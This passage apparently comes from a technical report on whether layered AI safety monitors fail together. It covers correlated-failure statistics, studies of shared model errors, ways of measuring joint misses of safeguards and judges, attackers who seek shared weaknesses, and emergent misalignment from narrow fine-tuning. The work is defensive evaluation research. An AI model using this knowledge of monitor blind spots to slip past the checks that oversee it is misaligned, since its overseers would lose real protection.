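The two filters in the opening example never interacted, but they often failed together because some requests were hard for both. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived a general formula for this effect in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

Take all the monitors that a training method might produce, and let t(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen one misses attack x. Now train two monitors separately. For a particular attack, their failures are independent, so both miss it with probability t(x)². But nobody knows in advance which attack will come. Averaging over the attacks gives

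P(both miss) = E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t).

The first term is the product of the two average miss rates. The second is the variance in difficulty between attacks, which can't be negative and is zero only if every attack is equally hard. The formula for monitors that share a test had the same form, but its variance was between sets of tests.

Suppose that 90 percent of attacks are easy, with t = 0.001, and 10 percent are hard, with t = 0.1. Then

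E[t] = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109

E[t]² = 0.000119

E[t²] = 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001001.

Both monitors miss the same attack about once in 1,000, which is 8.4 times the rate expected if their misses were independent. When one monitor misses an attack, there is a 92 percent chance that the attack was a hard one, so the probability that the other monitor also misses it rises from 1.1 percent to 9.2 percent.

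Adding monitors also helps less than their average miss rates suggest. Three monitors all miss the same attack about once in 10,000 attacks, which is 77 times the rate expected if their misses were independent. Each extra monitor reduces joint misses only about tenfold, because most of the attacks that the others miss are hard ones, and each monitor misses one in ten of those.

When systems vote, adding more of them can make the result worse. If 60 percent of the possible models get a certain question wrong, a randomly chosen model has a 60 percent chance of being wrong, but a majority of 15 has a 79 percent chance. Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a vote would need to fail less than once in a billion, if the average program failed twice in 10,000. Five would be enough if the programs failed independently, but it would take 17 if inputs varied modestly in difficulty.

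A low failure rate isn't evidence of independence, because the excess depends on how much difficulty varies. These results are averages over all the pairs that a method might produce, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that developers probably can't estimate t(x) for a new system, because that would take many separately developed versions. The model is therefore a good reason not to multiply two miss rates, but it doesn't supply the number to use instead.

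### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both systems come from the same process and so find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If methods A and B have difficulties t_A(x) and t_B(x), then

P(both miss) = E[t_A t_B] = E[t_A]E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when the attacks that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The table uses the numbers from the example above, where a tenth of the attacks are hard for each method, and changes only how much the two tenths overlap.

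| Share of A's hard attacks that are also hard for B | Joint misses per million attacks | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,001 | 8.4 times |
| Half | 511 | 4.3 times |
| One tenth | 119 | the same |
| None | 21 | 0.18 times |

Each monitor misses 1.09 percent of attacks in every row, so you can't tell from their separate scores which row a pair belongs to. When there is no overlap between the attacks each monitor finds hard, independent monitors would miss almost six times as many attacks as the pair does.

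Programs whose failures rarely coincide do exist in practice. Bishop describes two programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, each with a fault in a similar function. One fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other only a correct 1 into a 0, so the two programs could never be wrong at the same time.

To get this benefit, a developer has to make the methods differ in ways that change which inputs are hard. Using a different programming language did little for the coding agents because the geometry was the hard part. Training Kestrel from a new seed on similar text may do little for the same reason. Showing one monitor a command and the other its effects, as suggested earlier, is more promising because a command that looks harmless may have obviously harmful effects.

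### Shared errors across hundreds of models

Kim and colleagues, who found the unexplained match between a Google model and a Writer model mentioned earlier, mainly studied how similar models' errors are in general. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other by Stanford (Helm). They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and labelled 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand.

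For the leaderboards, the measure was how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60 percent on Helm and 42 percent on Hugging Face, where picking wrong answers at random would have given 13 percent. For the résumés, the measure was the correlation between two models' departures from the human ratings.

They then used regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds.

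| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Questions or résumé–job pairs | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
| Estimate for two models of average accuracy from different companies | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Added if they have the same company | 0.066 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| Added if they have the same architecture | 0.076 | not included | not included |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0.086 |

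The third row matters most for independence. Two ordinary models from different companies share far more of their wrong answers than chance would produce, and coming from the same company adds little. For the résumés, the company effect could be due to chance. On Helm, higher accuracy adds six times as much as coming from the same company. On Hugging Face, accuracy matters a little less than company or architecture.

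Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, the similarity measure that corrects for accuracy. This trend is a problem for developers, who would naturally choose the most accurate models available as safeguards. But it doesn't prove that better models reason more alike. An accurate model gets only the harder questions wrong, and those may have a single plausible wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally plausible.

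The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. This matters for monitors, because two monitors that both miss an attack have always made the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that covers both. Among the cases where at least one model is wrong, it counts the share where both give the same wrong answer.

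#### Two practical consequences

Kim and colleagues tested what happens when one model's answers serve as the answer key for others. This judge model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it counted shared mistakes as correct answers. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong.

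They also simulated a job market with 20 firms, each of which interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so this isn't a pure measure of shared error, but it shows that applicants gain little protection when 20 models review their résumés instead of one.

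More diverse models didn't always lead to better hires, though. Firms hired the best applicants when they all used recent models, which were more accurate but also more alike than randomly chosen ones.

### Flawed questions as a rival explanation

If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer, and their agreement will be scored as a shared error. This could also explain why accurate models seem to share more errors.

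Faulty answer keys could account for much of the agreement between the best models but much less of it between ordinary ones. Suppose a test's questions each have three wrong options, and 5 percent of the questions have a faulty answer key. Two strong models are both marked wrong on the same 12 percent of the questions, including all the faulty ones. Even if they choose at random among the wrong options on the rest, they will give the same answer on 61 percent of their joint errors, close to the Helm average. For two weaker models that are both marked wrong on the same 40 percent of the questions, the figure is only 42 percent.

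*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models in the study got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, and six of the seven turned out to have a wrong answer key or more than one right answer. When nearly all models give the same wrong answer, that is a good reason to check the question and its answer key.

But those seven questions come from a set of more than 12,000, and every pair of models had at least 994 errors in common. Even the least similar pair matched more often than random choice would explain. Bradley considers flawed questions the exception, but he examined only the most extreme cases. Questions on which 25 models agree could also be flawed.

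*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) provides a more direct check. It asked models for rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. At that correlation, averaging the estimates of 30 different models is equivalent to averaging those of only 1.65 independent ones. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those answers changed the models' average error on each item by only about 5 percent. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

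Models can also share wrong answers because of a test's format, without sharing any misunderstanding, as when two models both tend to guess "A". *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) compared 24 models and looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, beyond what differences in overall skill would explain. The largest pattern was a preference for particular answer letters, and it came mainly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After Ali accounted for this preference, little other structure remained. That result fits a simple version of the difficulty model, in which some questions are hard for nearly all models, better than the idea that models fall into groups with distinct gaps in their knowledge.

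### Current models and safety judgements

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested whether AI judges make mistakes on the same cases when they choose the better of two answers. On RewardBench, a standard test of such judges, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42. For pairs of Gemini models, the average was 0.40, so choosing judges from different companies brought no visible benefit.

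Suppose two judges are each wrong 11 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, the verdicts they agree on would be wrong only 1.5 percent of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.42, those verdicts would be wrong 6 percent of the time. Agreement would still be evidence, but it would cut the error rate by less than half.

The pattern was similar on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training, where six leading judges had an average error correlation of 0.41, making them worth about two independent judges. Comparing two finished answers is closer to a monitor's work than exam questions are, but it is still easier to standardise than spotting an attack in progress. The jailbreak study of twins also supports this, since even its least related models had similar weaknesses, though those models were small and had the same safety training.

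Leading judges had much less in common with open-weight judges, whose weights anyone can download. The average correlation between the two groups was only 0.07 on RewardBench. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, and the open-weight judges were less accurate on that test. Still, it suggests that an evaluator who wants a model with different weaknesses may find one more easily by choosing a different kind of model than by choosing another company's flagship.

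In specialised subjects, models can share misconceptions that make a majority vote wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Even when errors are independent, a vote can be less accurate than its best member if the other members are weak enough, but 15 independent models that were each right only 70 percent of the time would produce a correct majority 95 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but a majority vote can't identify which one.

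Forecasting errors can be correlated because events are unpredictable, even when the models share no flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It describes the three as effectively one forecaster with some noise. But a forecast's error is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so two perfect forecasters who both gave an event a 70 percent chance would have identical errors whether or not it happened. The study cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which suggests that unpredictability isn't the whole explanation, but those figures come from other research and may not be comparable.

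### How much separate training is worth

Suppose Heron's developer wants to claim that two monitors, each of which misses 1 attack in 100, will both miss only 1 attack in 10,000. In practice, a claim that strong requires separate training runs. Two monitors from the same run share all of its chance effects, so the developer would need strong evidence that post-training had given them different weaknesses.

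Separate runs remove only that common cause. If the developer trains both monitors by the same method, Eckhardt and Lee's model implies that both will miss an attack at an average rate of at least 1 in 10,000, and possibly as high as 1 in 100. To expect a lower rate, the developer needs evidence that the attacks one monitor is more likely to miss are ones the other is more likely to catch.

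## Measure whether two safeguards fail together

An evaluator can find out whether Kestrel catches the attacks that Heron Guard misses by running both monitors on the same attacks and counting the results. The measurement has five steps.

1. Decide what counts as a failure.
2. Run both safeguards on every case.
3. Count the cases that both miss, that only one misses, and that neither misses.
4. Compare the number of joint misses with a baseline, such as the number expected if the failures were independent.
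5. Report how much the result could change with a different sample of cases.

### Counting the four outcomes

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should block, such as destroying data or exposing passwords. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that search the text of an action for suspicious patterns. The others were four AI judges, one built on GPT-5.5 and three on Claude models. The table shows the results for two pairs of safeguards.

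| Outcome | Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | Rules and Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 29 | 7 |
| Only Haiku misses, or only the rules miss | 30 | 68 |
| Only Opus misses | 30 | 52 |
| Neither misses | 471 | 433 |
| Joint misses expected under independence | 6 | 8 |

Haiku misses fewer actions than the rules do (59 compared with 75), but the rules work much better alongside Opus. They catch 88 percent of the 59 actions that Opus misses, while Haiku catches 51 percent. The pattern was similar for the other pairs. Correlations between two judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.60, while those between the rules and a judge were all within 0.05 of zero. A fifth judge, built on a DeepSeek model, was about as correlated with the other judges as they were with one another.

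The rules did worse on 87 actions from cloud computing and other areas they don't target, missing 46 of them. The correlation also depends on which cases are tested. When Yang used another team's collection of risky code, where every safeguard missed most cases, the failures of the rules and the judges were only about midway between independent and fully shared.

The results depend on what counts as a failure. The GPT-5.5 judge answered "review", a request for a human to decide, for 47 of the 560 actions. If "review" counts as a catch, as in the table, this judge missed only 8 actions and was the most accurate of the four. If it counts as a miss, the judge missed 55 and its accuracy was unremarkable. This choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions. An evaluator should make it before seeing any results, based on what would happen in practice. If nobody will read the request in time to stop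 the action, "review" should count as a miss.

Records from a live system often can't replace a test in which both safeguards see every case. Suppose Kestrel sees only the attacks that Heron Guard has let through. Multiplying Heron Guard's miss rate by Kestrel's miss rate on those attacks gives exactly the joint miss rate, so the two will look independent however correlated their failures are. Medical researchers have a similar problem when only some patients receive a second test. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) warn in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that ignoring this generally biases estimates of a test's accuracy.

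### The joint failure formula

Let A be 1 if the first safeguard fails on a case and 0 if it doesn't, and define B in the same way for the second. Their average values are the failure rates p₁ and p₂. The product AB is 1 only when both fail, so its average is P(both fail). The covariance of A and B is therefore

Cov(A, B) = E[AB] − E[A]E[B] = P(both fail) − p₁p₂.

A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1−p). The correlation r is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. Rearranging gives

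P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

Suppose each safeguard misses 5 percent of attacks and r is 0.4. The first term is 0.0025 and the second is 0.4 × 0.0475 = 0.019, so 2.15 percent of attacks, or about 1 in 47, get past both safeguards. Someone who assumed independence would expect 1 in 400. The second safeguard is still useful because it stops 57 percent of the attacks the first one misses, but it would stop 95 percent if the two failed independently.

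The formula is exact for any two safeguards and any set of cases. But r depends on the cases as well as the safeguards, so an evaluator shouldn't combine an r from one test with failure rates from another.

The possible values of r also depend on the failure rates. If p₁ is the smaller rate, the highest possible correlation is

r_max = √(p₁(1−p₂)/(p₂(1−p₁))).

For safeguards that miss 1 percent and 10 percent of attacks, the highest possible correlation is 0.30. At that value, the weaker safeguard catches nothing that the stronger one misses, though 0.30 may sound moderate. The lowest possible correlation can be very close to zero. Two safeguards that each miss 5 percent of attacks and never fail together have an r of −0.05. Yang therefore also reports each correlation as a share of its maximum. The median share was 70 percent for two judges and about zero for the rules paired with a judge.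 Reporting the joint failure rate next to r is the simplest solution.

### How many cases to test

If the true joint failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no joint failures in n separate cases is (1−q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n, so an evaluator who sees no joint failures can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.0025, the rate implied by independence in the example above, takes at least 1,200 cases.

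That is a minimum, and the test will usually fail if the safeguards are exactly independent. With a true rate of 0.0025, we would expect three joint failures in 1,200 cases and would see none only 5 percent of the time. A single joint failure raises the number of cases needed to about 1,900. It is more realistic to try to show that the rate is less than twice what independence implies. With 2,400 cases and the expected six joint failures, the upper limit is 0.0049.

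Finding a strong correlation takes far fewer cases. If r is 0.4, we would expect about four joint failures in 200 cases, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 percent. A small test can therefore rule out independence but can't establish it.

Yang concludes that the test detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but did not establish independence. On one set of 129 dangerous actions, the rules and a judge never failed together, but a joint failure rate of up to 2.3 percent is still possible. Across all 560 actions, the rules and the GPT-5.5 judge both missed the same two, when one would be expected if they failed independently. The odds ratio, which is 1 for independent failures, had a 90 percent interval from 0.3 to 10.

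Drug researchers use the 3/n rule when nobody in a trial has a bad reaction. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that such a trial doesn't prove a drug is harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for bad reactions. The same caution applies to testing safeguards, because a grader that overlooks successful attacks will also report no joint failures.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. If 60 attacks are each reworded 20 times, the limit may be close to 5 percent (3/60), not 0.25 percent (3/1,200).

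Stronger claims require many more test cases. Showing that two monitors jointly miss fewer than 1 attack in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases. If the first monitor misses 1 percent of them, the evaluator can save effort by running the second only on those 300 or so. This is enough to measure the joint failure rate, but not the second monitor's own failure rate or the correlation between the two monitors' failures.

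### Three measures of shared failure

So far, both safeguards have received identical inputs. Security testers often test each safeguard separately instead, adapting their prompts to it and recording which harmful requests get through. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that this measures a different quantity, and that neither kind of test shows how well the safeguards work together.

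| Quantity | How to measure it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared requests | Test each safeguard separately, with prompts adapted to it | Whether the same harmful requests can get past each safeguard |
| Shared prompts | Give both safeguards identical prompts | How often both miss the same input |
| Remaining failures | Test the assembled system | How often a harmful request gets past everything |

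The joint failure formula should use only the result for prompts given to both safeguards. Suppose testers can get the same 60 of 100 harmful requests past either Heron Guard or Kestrel, but with different prompts for each. Each monitor might catch every prompt that fooled the other, so that no prompt in the test gets past both. Even then, the combined system wouldn't necessarily be safe, because an attacker would look for new prompts that get past both monitors, and the separate tests don't show how often that would succeed. Safeguards can also interfere with each other, for example when one changes the text that the next one reads.

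#### A baseline without safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small chat model that is easy to misuse. The safeguards included a filter for unusual text, a separate guard model, and two probes, which are classifiers that read the chat model's activations. The researchers used an automated test to try to get 100 harmful requests past each safeguard, and repeated it three times with new random choices.

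They also ran the test three times on Vicuna with no safeguards. The requests that succeeded in one run tended to succeed in the others, with correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564 between runs, or 0.620 on average. This overlap comes from the model, the requests and the test, since there were no safeguards to share a weakness. Two safeguards that did nothing would have about the same correlation, so an evaluator can attribute some of the overlap to a pair of safeguards only if their correlation exceeds this baseline.

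None of the 21 pairs clearly exceeded the baseline of 0.620. Five were above it by at most 0.026, but the three estimates of the baseline differed by up to 0.094, and a typical 95 percent interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. When the researchers replaced the automated grades with one person's labels wherever they had them, the baseline fell to 0.594 and no pair exceeded it. The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, because the guard model blocked almost everything in this test and had too few failures to correlate with the other models' failures.

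The baseline needs several runs. After two runs on Vicuna, no pair exceeded it, but the third run lowered it enough that five pairs did. On Llama 2, a model that refuses more readily, the three estimates were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, which is too wide a range for a useful comparison.

Much of the overlap arose because some requests got through more easily than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation among the 15 pairs without the guard model fell 71 percent, from 0.585 to 0.171. They also used a second method, which estimated how much correlation would arise from differences in difficulty alone, and attributed 83 percent of the correlation to difficulty. These shares don't carry over to other models. On Llama 2, the first method gave only 34 percent.

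These results don't show that the safeguards are independent. A correlation near the baseline is still about 0.62, and the intervals are wide enough to include a moderate excess over that baseline. The experiment just doesn't identify particular combinations of safeguards as the source of the overlap. The reason for the overlap is secondary for a redundancy claim, because the harm still gets through if two safeguards fail together on a request that is hard for both.

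#### Identical prompts and the assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed then gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts. The text filter and one of the probes blocked none of them, so both sets of results were those of the unprotected model and had a correlation of exactly 1. Such a correlation would normally suggest an identical weakness. An evaluator can detect that the safeguards blocked nothing by running the unprotected model on the same prompts.

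The same check can show that a safeguard is less useful than its block rate suggests. On Llama 2, the other probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its results still had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed without the probe.

Finally, the researchers tested the safeguards together. Without the guard model, harmful requests got past the other six in 57.3 percent of attempts. The separate tests would have predicted 47.3 percent, the share of requests that got past every one of the six. The best single safeguard let through 64.7 percent, so combining them helped, but by 7 points instead of the predicted 17. On Llama 2, the six together let through 6.3 percent instead of the predicted 1.3 percent, and did no better than the best single safeguard.

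The separate tests also underestimated how often the full system would refuse harmless requests. Based on those tests, all seven safeguards together would refuse 60 of 100 harmless prompts to Vicuna, but the assembled system refused 83. For 23 of the prompts, the system refused even though no safeguard had caused a refusal on its own.

Both chat models are small and old, and the test covered only single prompts, not long conversations. These gaps may be very different in size for current systems. The reasons for measuring the three quantities separately don't depend on model size.

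### Predicting joint errors from ordinary text

Testing every pair of monitors can take a lot of work, so it would help to know in advance which models are likely to fail together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou looked for signs of this in how models write. They collected about 190,000 answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used compression software to measure how much the models' texts differed.

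Compression shortens a text by exploiting patterns in it. If two texts have similar patterns, compressing them together takes less space than compressing each one separately. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

For example, if two answers each compress to 100 bytes and together compress to 160, their distance is 0.6. Some of this distance reflects only which characters the models use. To remove that part, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes in each answer, measured the distances again, and subtracted the distances predicted from the shuffled texts.

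They then compared the distances with how often each of the 703 pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, beyond what chance would explain. Pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer errors. The partial correlation was −0.216 (95 percent interval −0.309 to −0.122), after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The average score for shared errors, where 0 is the level expected by chance, fell from 0.167 in the closest band of pairs to 0.086 in the most distant.

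The method doesn't require access to weights or answers to the benchmark questions, so an outside evaluator could use it on closed models. Twenty candidate monitors form 190 pairs, and the distances could help decide which pairs to test first.

It is too weak to replace those tests. After the controls, a correlation of −0.216 corresponds to only about 5 percent of the variation in how the pairs rank. The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks, but its interval excluded zero on only four. The result also depends on the correction for characters, without which greater distance went with slightly more shared errors. Even the most distant pairs shared more errors than chance would explain. The errors were wrong answers to benchmark questions, so nobody yet knows whether the distances predict which attacks two monitors will both miss.

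### Opponents who look for shared weaknesses

As in the opening example, an attacker who sends only hard cases gets past both safeguards much more often than the average joint failure rate suggests. A test on random cases may not reveal that these hard cases exist. Suppose two monitors miss the same 1 in 10,000 attacks, all of one unusual kind. An evaluator who tests 1,200 random attacks has an 89 percent chance of seeing no joint failures, but an attacker who discovers the unusual kind can get past both monitors every time.

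Attackers can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. If each new attempt has a 0.0025 chance of getting past both safeguards, someone who makes 1,000 separate attempts has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Even a test that adapts to a safeguard may miss its main weakness. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's first test on Vicuna, the guard model let through 3 percent of attempts. A second automated test, which used a different method and about a thirtieth as many prompts, got past it in 19 percent of attempts. The six other safeguards did much better against the second test than against the first. The researchers conclude that any measure of how differently safeguards fail applies only to a particular combination of safeguards, attacker and model. Yang's test had no attacker who adapted to the safeguards, so the low correlation between the rules and the judges is not evidence that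 the pair would withstand such an attacker.

An evaluator should therefore measure joint failures on ordinary cases, have testers try to defeat the assembled system, and report how much effort the testers made. However many attempts fail, the 3/n rule doesn't bound what a different attacker could do. When Alotaibi and Ahmed had no success in 300 attempts against all seven safeguards on Llama 2, they reported that they had found no successful attack within their search budget, rather than a failure rate of zero.

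### Common mistakes

Several other mistakes can make a pair of safeguards look better or worse than it is.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Judging a pair by each safeguard's own score | One score improves, but the number of joint misses stays the same |
| Giving away the answer in the test case | Misses disappear when a safeguard can read the description of the case |
| Letting a model change during the test | The log of which model answered lists more than one version |
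| Reusing random choices in runs that should be separate | The runs produce many identical prompts |
| Counting a missing grade as a safe result | Missing grades are most common where attacks succeed |
| Treating disagreement as independence | The report says how often two safeguards disagree, but not how often both fail |
| Working out a whole stack's failure rate from pairs | The stack has three or more safeguards, but the report gives only pairwise correlations |

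Yang's study contains examples of the first three. Adding rules for cloud computing cut the miss rate of the rules alone from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, counting requests for review as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Written descriptions of the dangerous actions often named the threat, and when the DeepSeek judge could read them, its misses on the 87 actions mentioned earlier fell from 7 to 0. The service answered 50 of 112 batches with an older version of Claude Opus than Yang had requested, so the Opus results in the first table mix two versions. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the older version was the model name recorded with each answer.

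Alotaibi and Ahmed found that an earlier version of their study had reused random choices. If neither safeguard interfered with the search for prompts, the test could replay the same search against both, which made them look more alike. Their automated grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader found that the attack had succeeded in 167 of those, so counting them as safe would have made the safeguards look better than they were.

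Disagreement is misleading because it depends on how often the safeguards fail. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) uses the identity

average failure rate = joint failure rate + ½ × disagreement rate.

Two independent safeguards that each miss 1 percent of attacks disagree on about 2 percent of attacks. Two safeguards that each miss 5 percent and share four fifths of their misses also disagree on 2 percent. One attack in 10,000 gets past both safeguards in the first pair, compared with one in 25 in the second.

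Pairwise results can't determine how often three or more safeguards all fail. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of attack and three safeguards, A, B and C. In one system, A and B miss the first kind, A and C miss the second, B and C miss the third, and all three catch the fourth. In another, all three miss the first kind, only A misses the second, only B misses the third, and only C misses the fourth. In both systems, each safeguard misses half of all attacks and each pair jointly misses a quarter, as independence implies. But no attack gets past all three safeguards in the first system, while a quarter of attacks do in the second.

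Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent (95 percent interval, 3.0 to 8.1 percent). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted only 2.3 percent. To learn how often a whole stack of safeguards fails, an evaluator has to count the cases that get past all of them.

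## When tests of one model may stand for another

Heron's developer updates Heron Guard every month and can't repeat every safety test each time, so it will want to reuse old results. This is reasonable only if the old and new versions behave alike. The developer may overestimate how much related models have in common, which is the opposite of the danger in a redundancy claim. The study of twins is encouraging, since repeating the safety training on one pretrained model hardly changed which jailbreaks worked. But the twins' training differed only in the order of the examples, and real updates usually change more than that.

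### Branches that diverge under further training

The six OLMo branches that Lu and colleagues trained show how two models that match at one stage can differ later. The safety branch had been trained on harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. Before the last round of training, it refused no more often than the web branch, but it lost less of its refusal during that round. A higher starting rate therefore doesn't explain the smaller loss.

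The safety text had this protective effect only when it came last. The researchers trained two more branches on the same safety text and web text, in opposite orders. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, refusal fell by 21 points when the safety text came last and by 36 when it came first. The protection doesn't seem to come from learning the wording of refusals, because another branch was trained on discussions of how AI should behave, which contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, and it gained no consistent protection.

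A final round of training can change how often two branches refuse, and by different amounts, even when the training has nothing to do with refusal. When Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach two branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, both reached about 59 percent accuracy, but the refusal rate fell by 17 points in the web branch and 6 in the safety branch. So if two versions of Heron match today and both then get the same update, the developer has to test both again.

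The size of the effect in a leading model is unclear. The branches split off after only 49 billion tokens, so a small amount of text made up a relatively large share of their training. On the full set of test prompts, refusal fell 9.1 points less in the safety branch than in the web branch. When the researchers split the model after 504 billion tokens instead, the advantage was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 between repetitions, and after 4 trillion tokens it was about 0.5 points. They attribute the decline to the final text making up a smaller share of training. But they didn't test a final share of 1 percent after 4 trillion tokens, which would take 40 billion tokens. Developers train on that much text at the end of a run, as in the 47-billion-token OLMo side branch mentioned earlier.

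The safety branch had also remained more likely to refuse requests, but that isn't the same as having better judgement. It refused more harmless requests that only looked dangerous, and a classifier of harmful content found at most a weak difference between the two branches' answers.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that fine-tuning a model on mathematics problems with invalid solutions makes it more inclined to evil behaviour in general. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, even when researchers train only a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

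Researchers still dispute why such narrow training has such broad effects. It may strengthen something already in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's activations that existed before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning normally led the model to give misaligned answers 27.7 percent of the time. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned also produced broad misalignment. If this explanation is right, the amount of training is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change.

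The change is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This might eventually help an evaluator decide which questions to ask again.

The size of some reported effects is open to doubt. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Models had seemed to recover quickly after a little corrective training, but most of this recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that applying a different judge or threshold to the same outputs substantially changes misalignment scores, and that the usual measure can fail to distinguish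 misalignment from a general loss of ability.

These doubts are a reason to measure carefully, and they don't justify skipping the measurement. If superficial features of a dataset can determine whether a model becomes misaligned, developers will find it harder to predict which updates are harmless.

General tests can miss the problem too. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) with three techniques that appear to remove emergent misalignment. Developers can mix the harmful examples with ordinary ones, fine-tune the model on harmless data afterwards, or add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model doesn't learn it as a default. With all three, general tests no longer detected the misalignment, but it still appeared on prompts that resembled the original training data. If Heron's developer has fine-tuned Heron on customer-service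 transcripts, it should therefore include similar conversations in the tests it repeats.

### One model in European law

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, so regulators need to know what counts as a single model. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model broadly, as starting with its large pretraining run and including everything its provider does to it afterwards. Heron, its checkpoints and Heron Guard are therefore one model, and Kestrel is another. Heron Mini is harder to classify because the guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it difficult to tell whether two systems are the same model.

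A different company that modifies Heron becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training computation, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

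If Heron took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a company that fine-tunes it with 10²³ operations has used a hundredth of what the threshold requires. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Yet *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes institutions whose fine-tuning quickly had a material effect on a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original training computation. The experiments on emergent misalignment also used very little computation.

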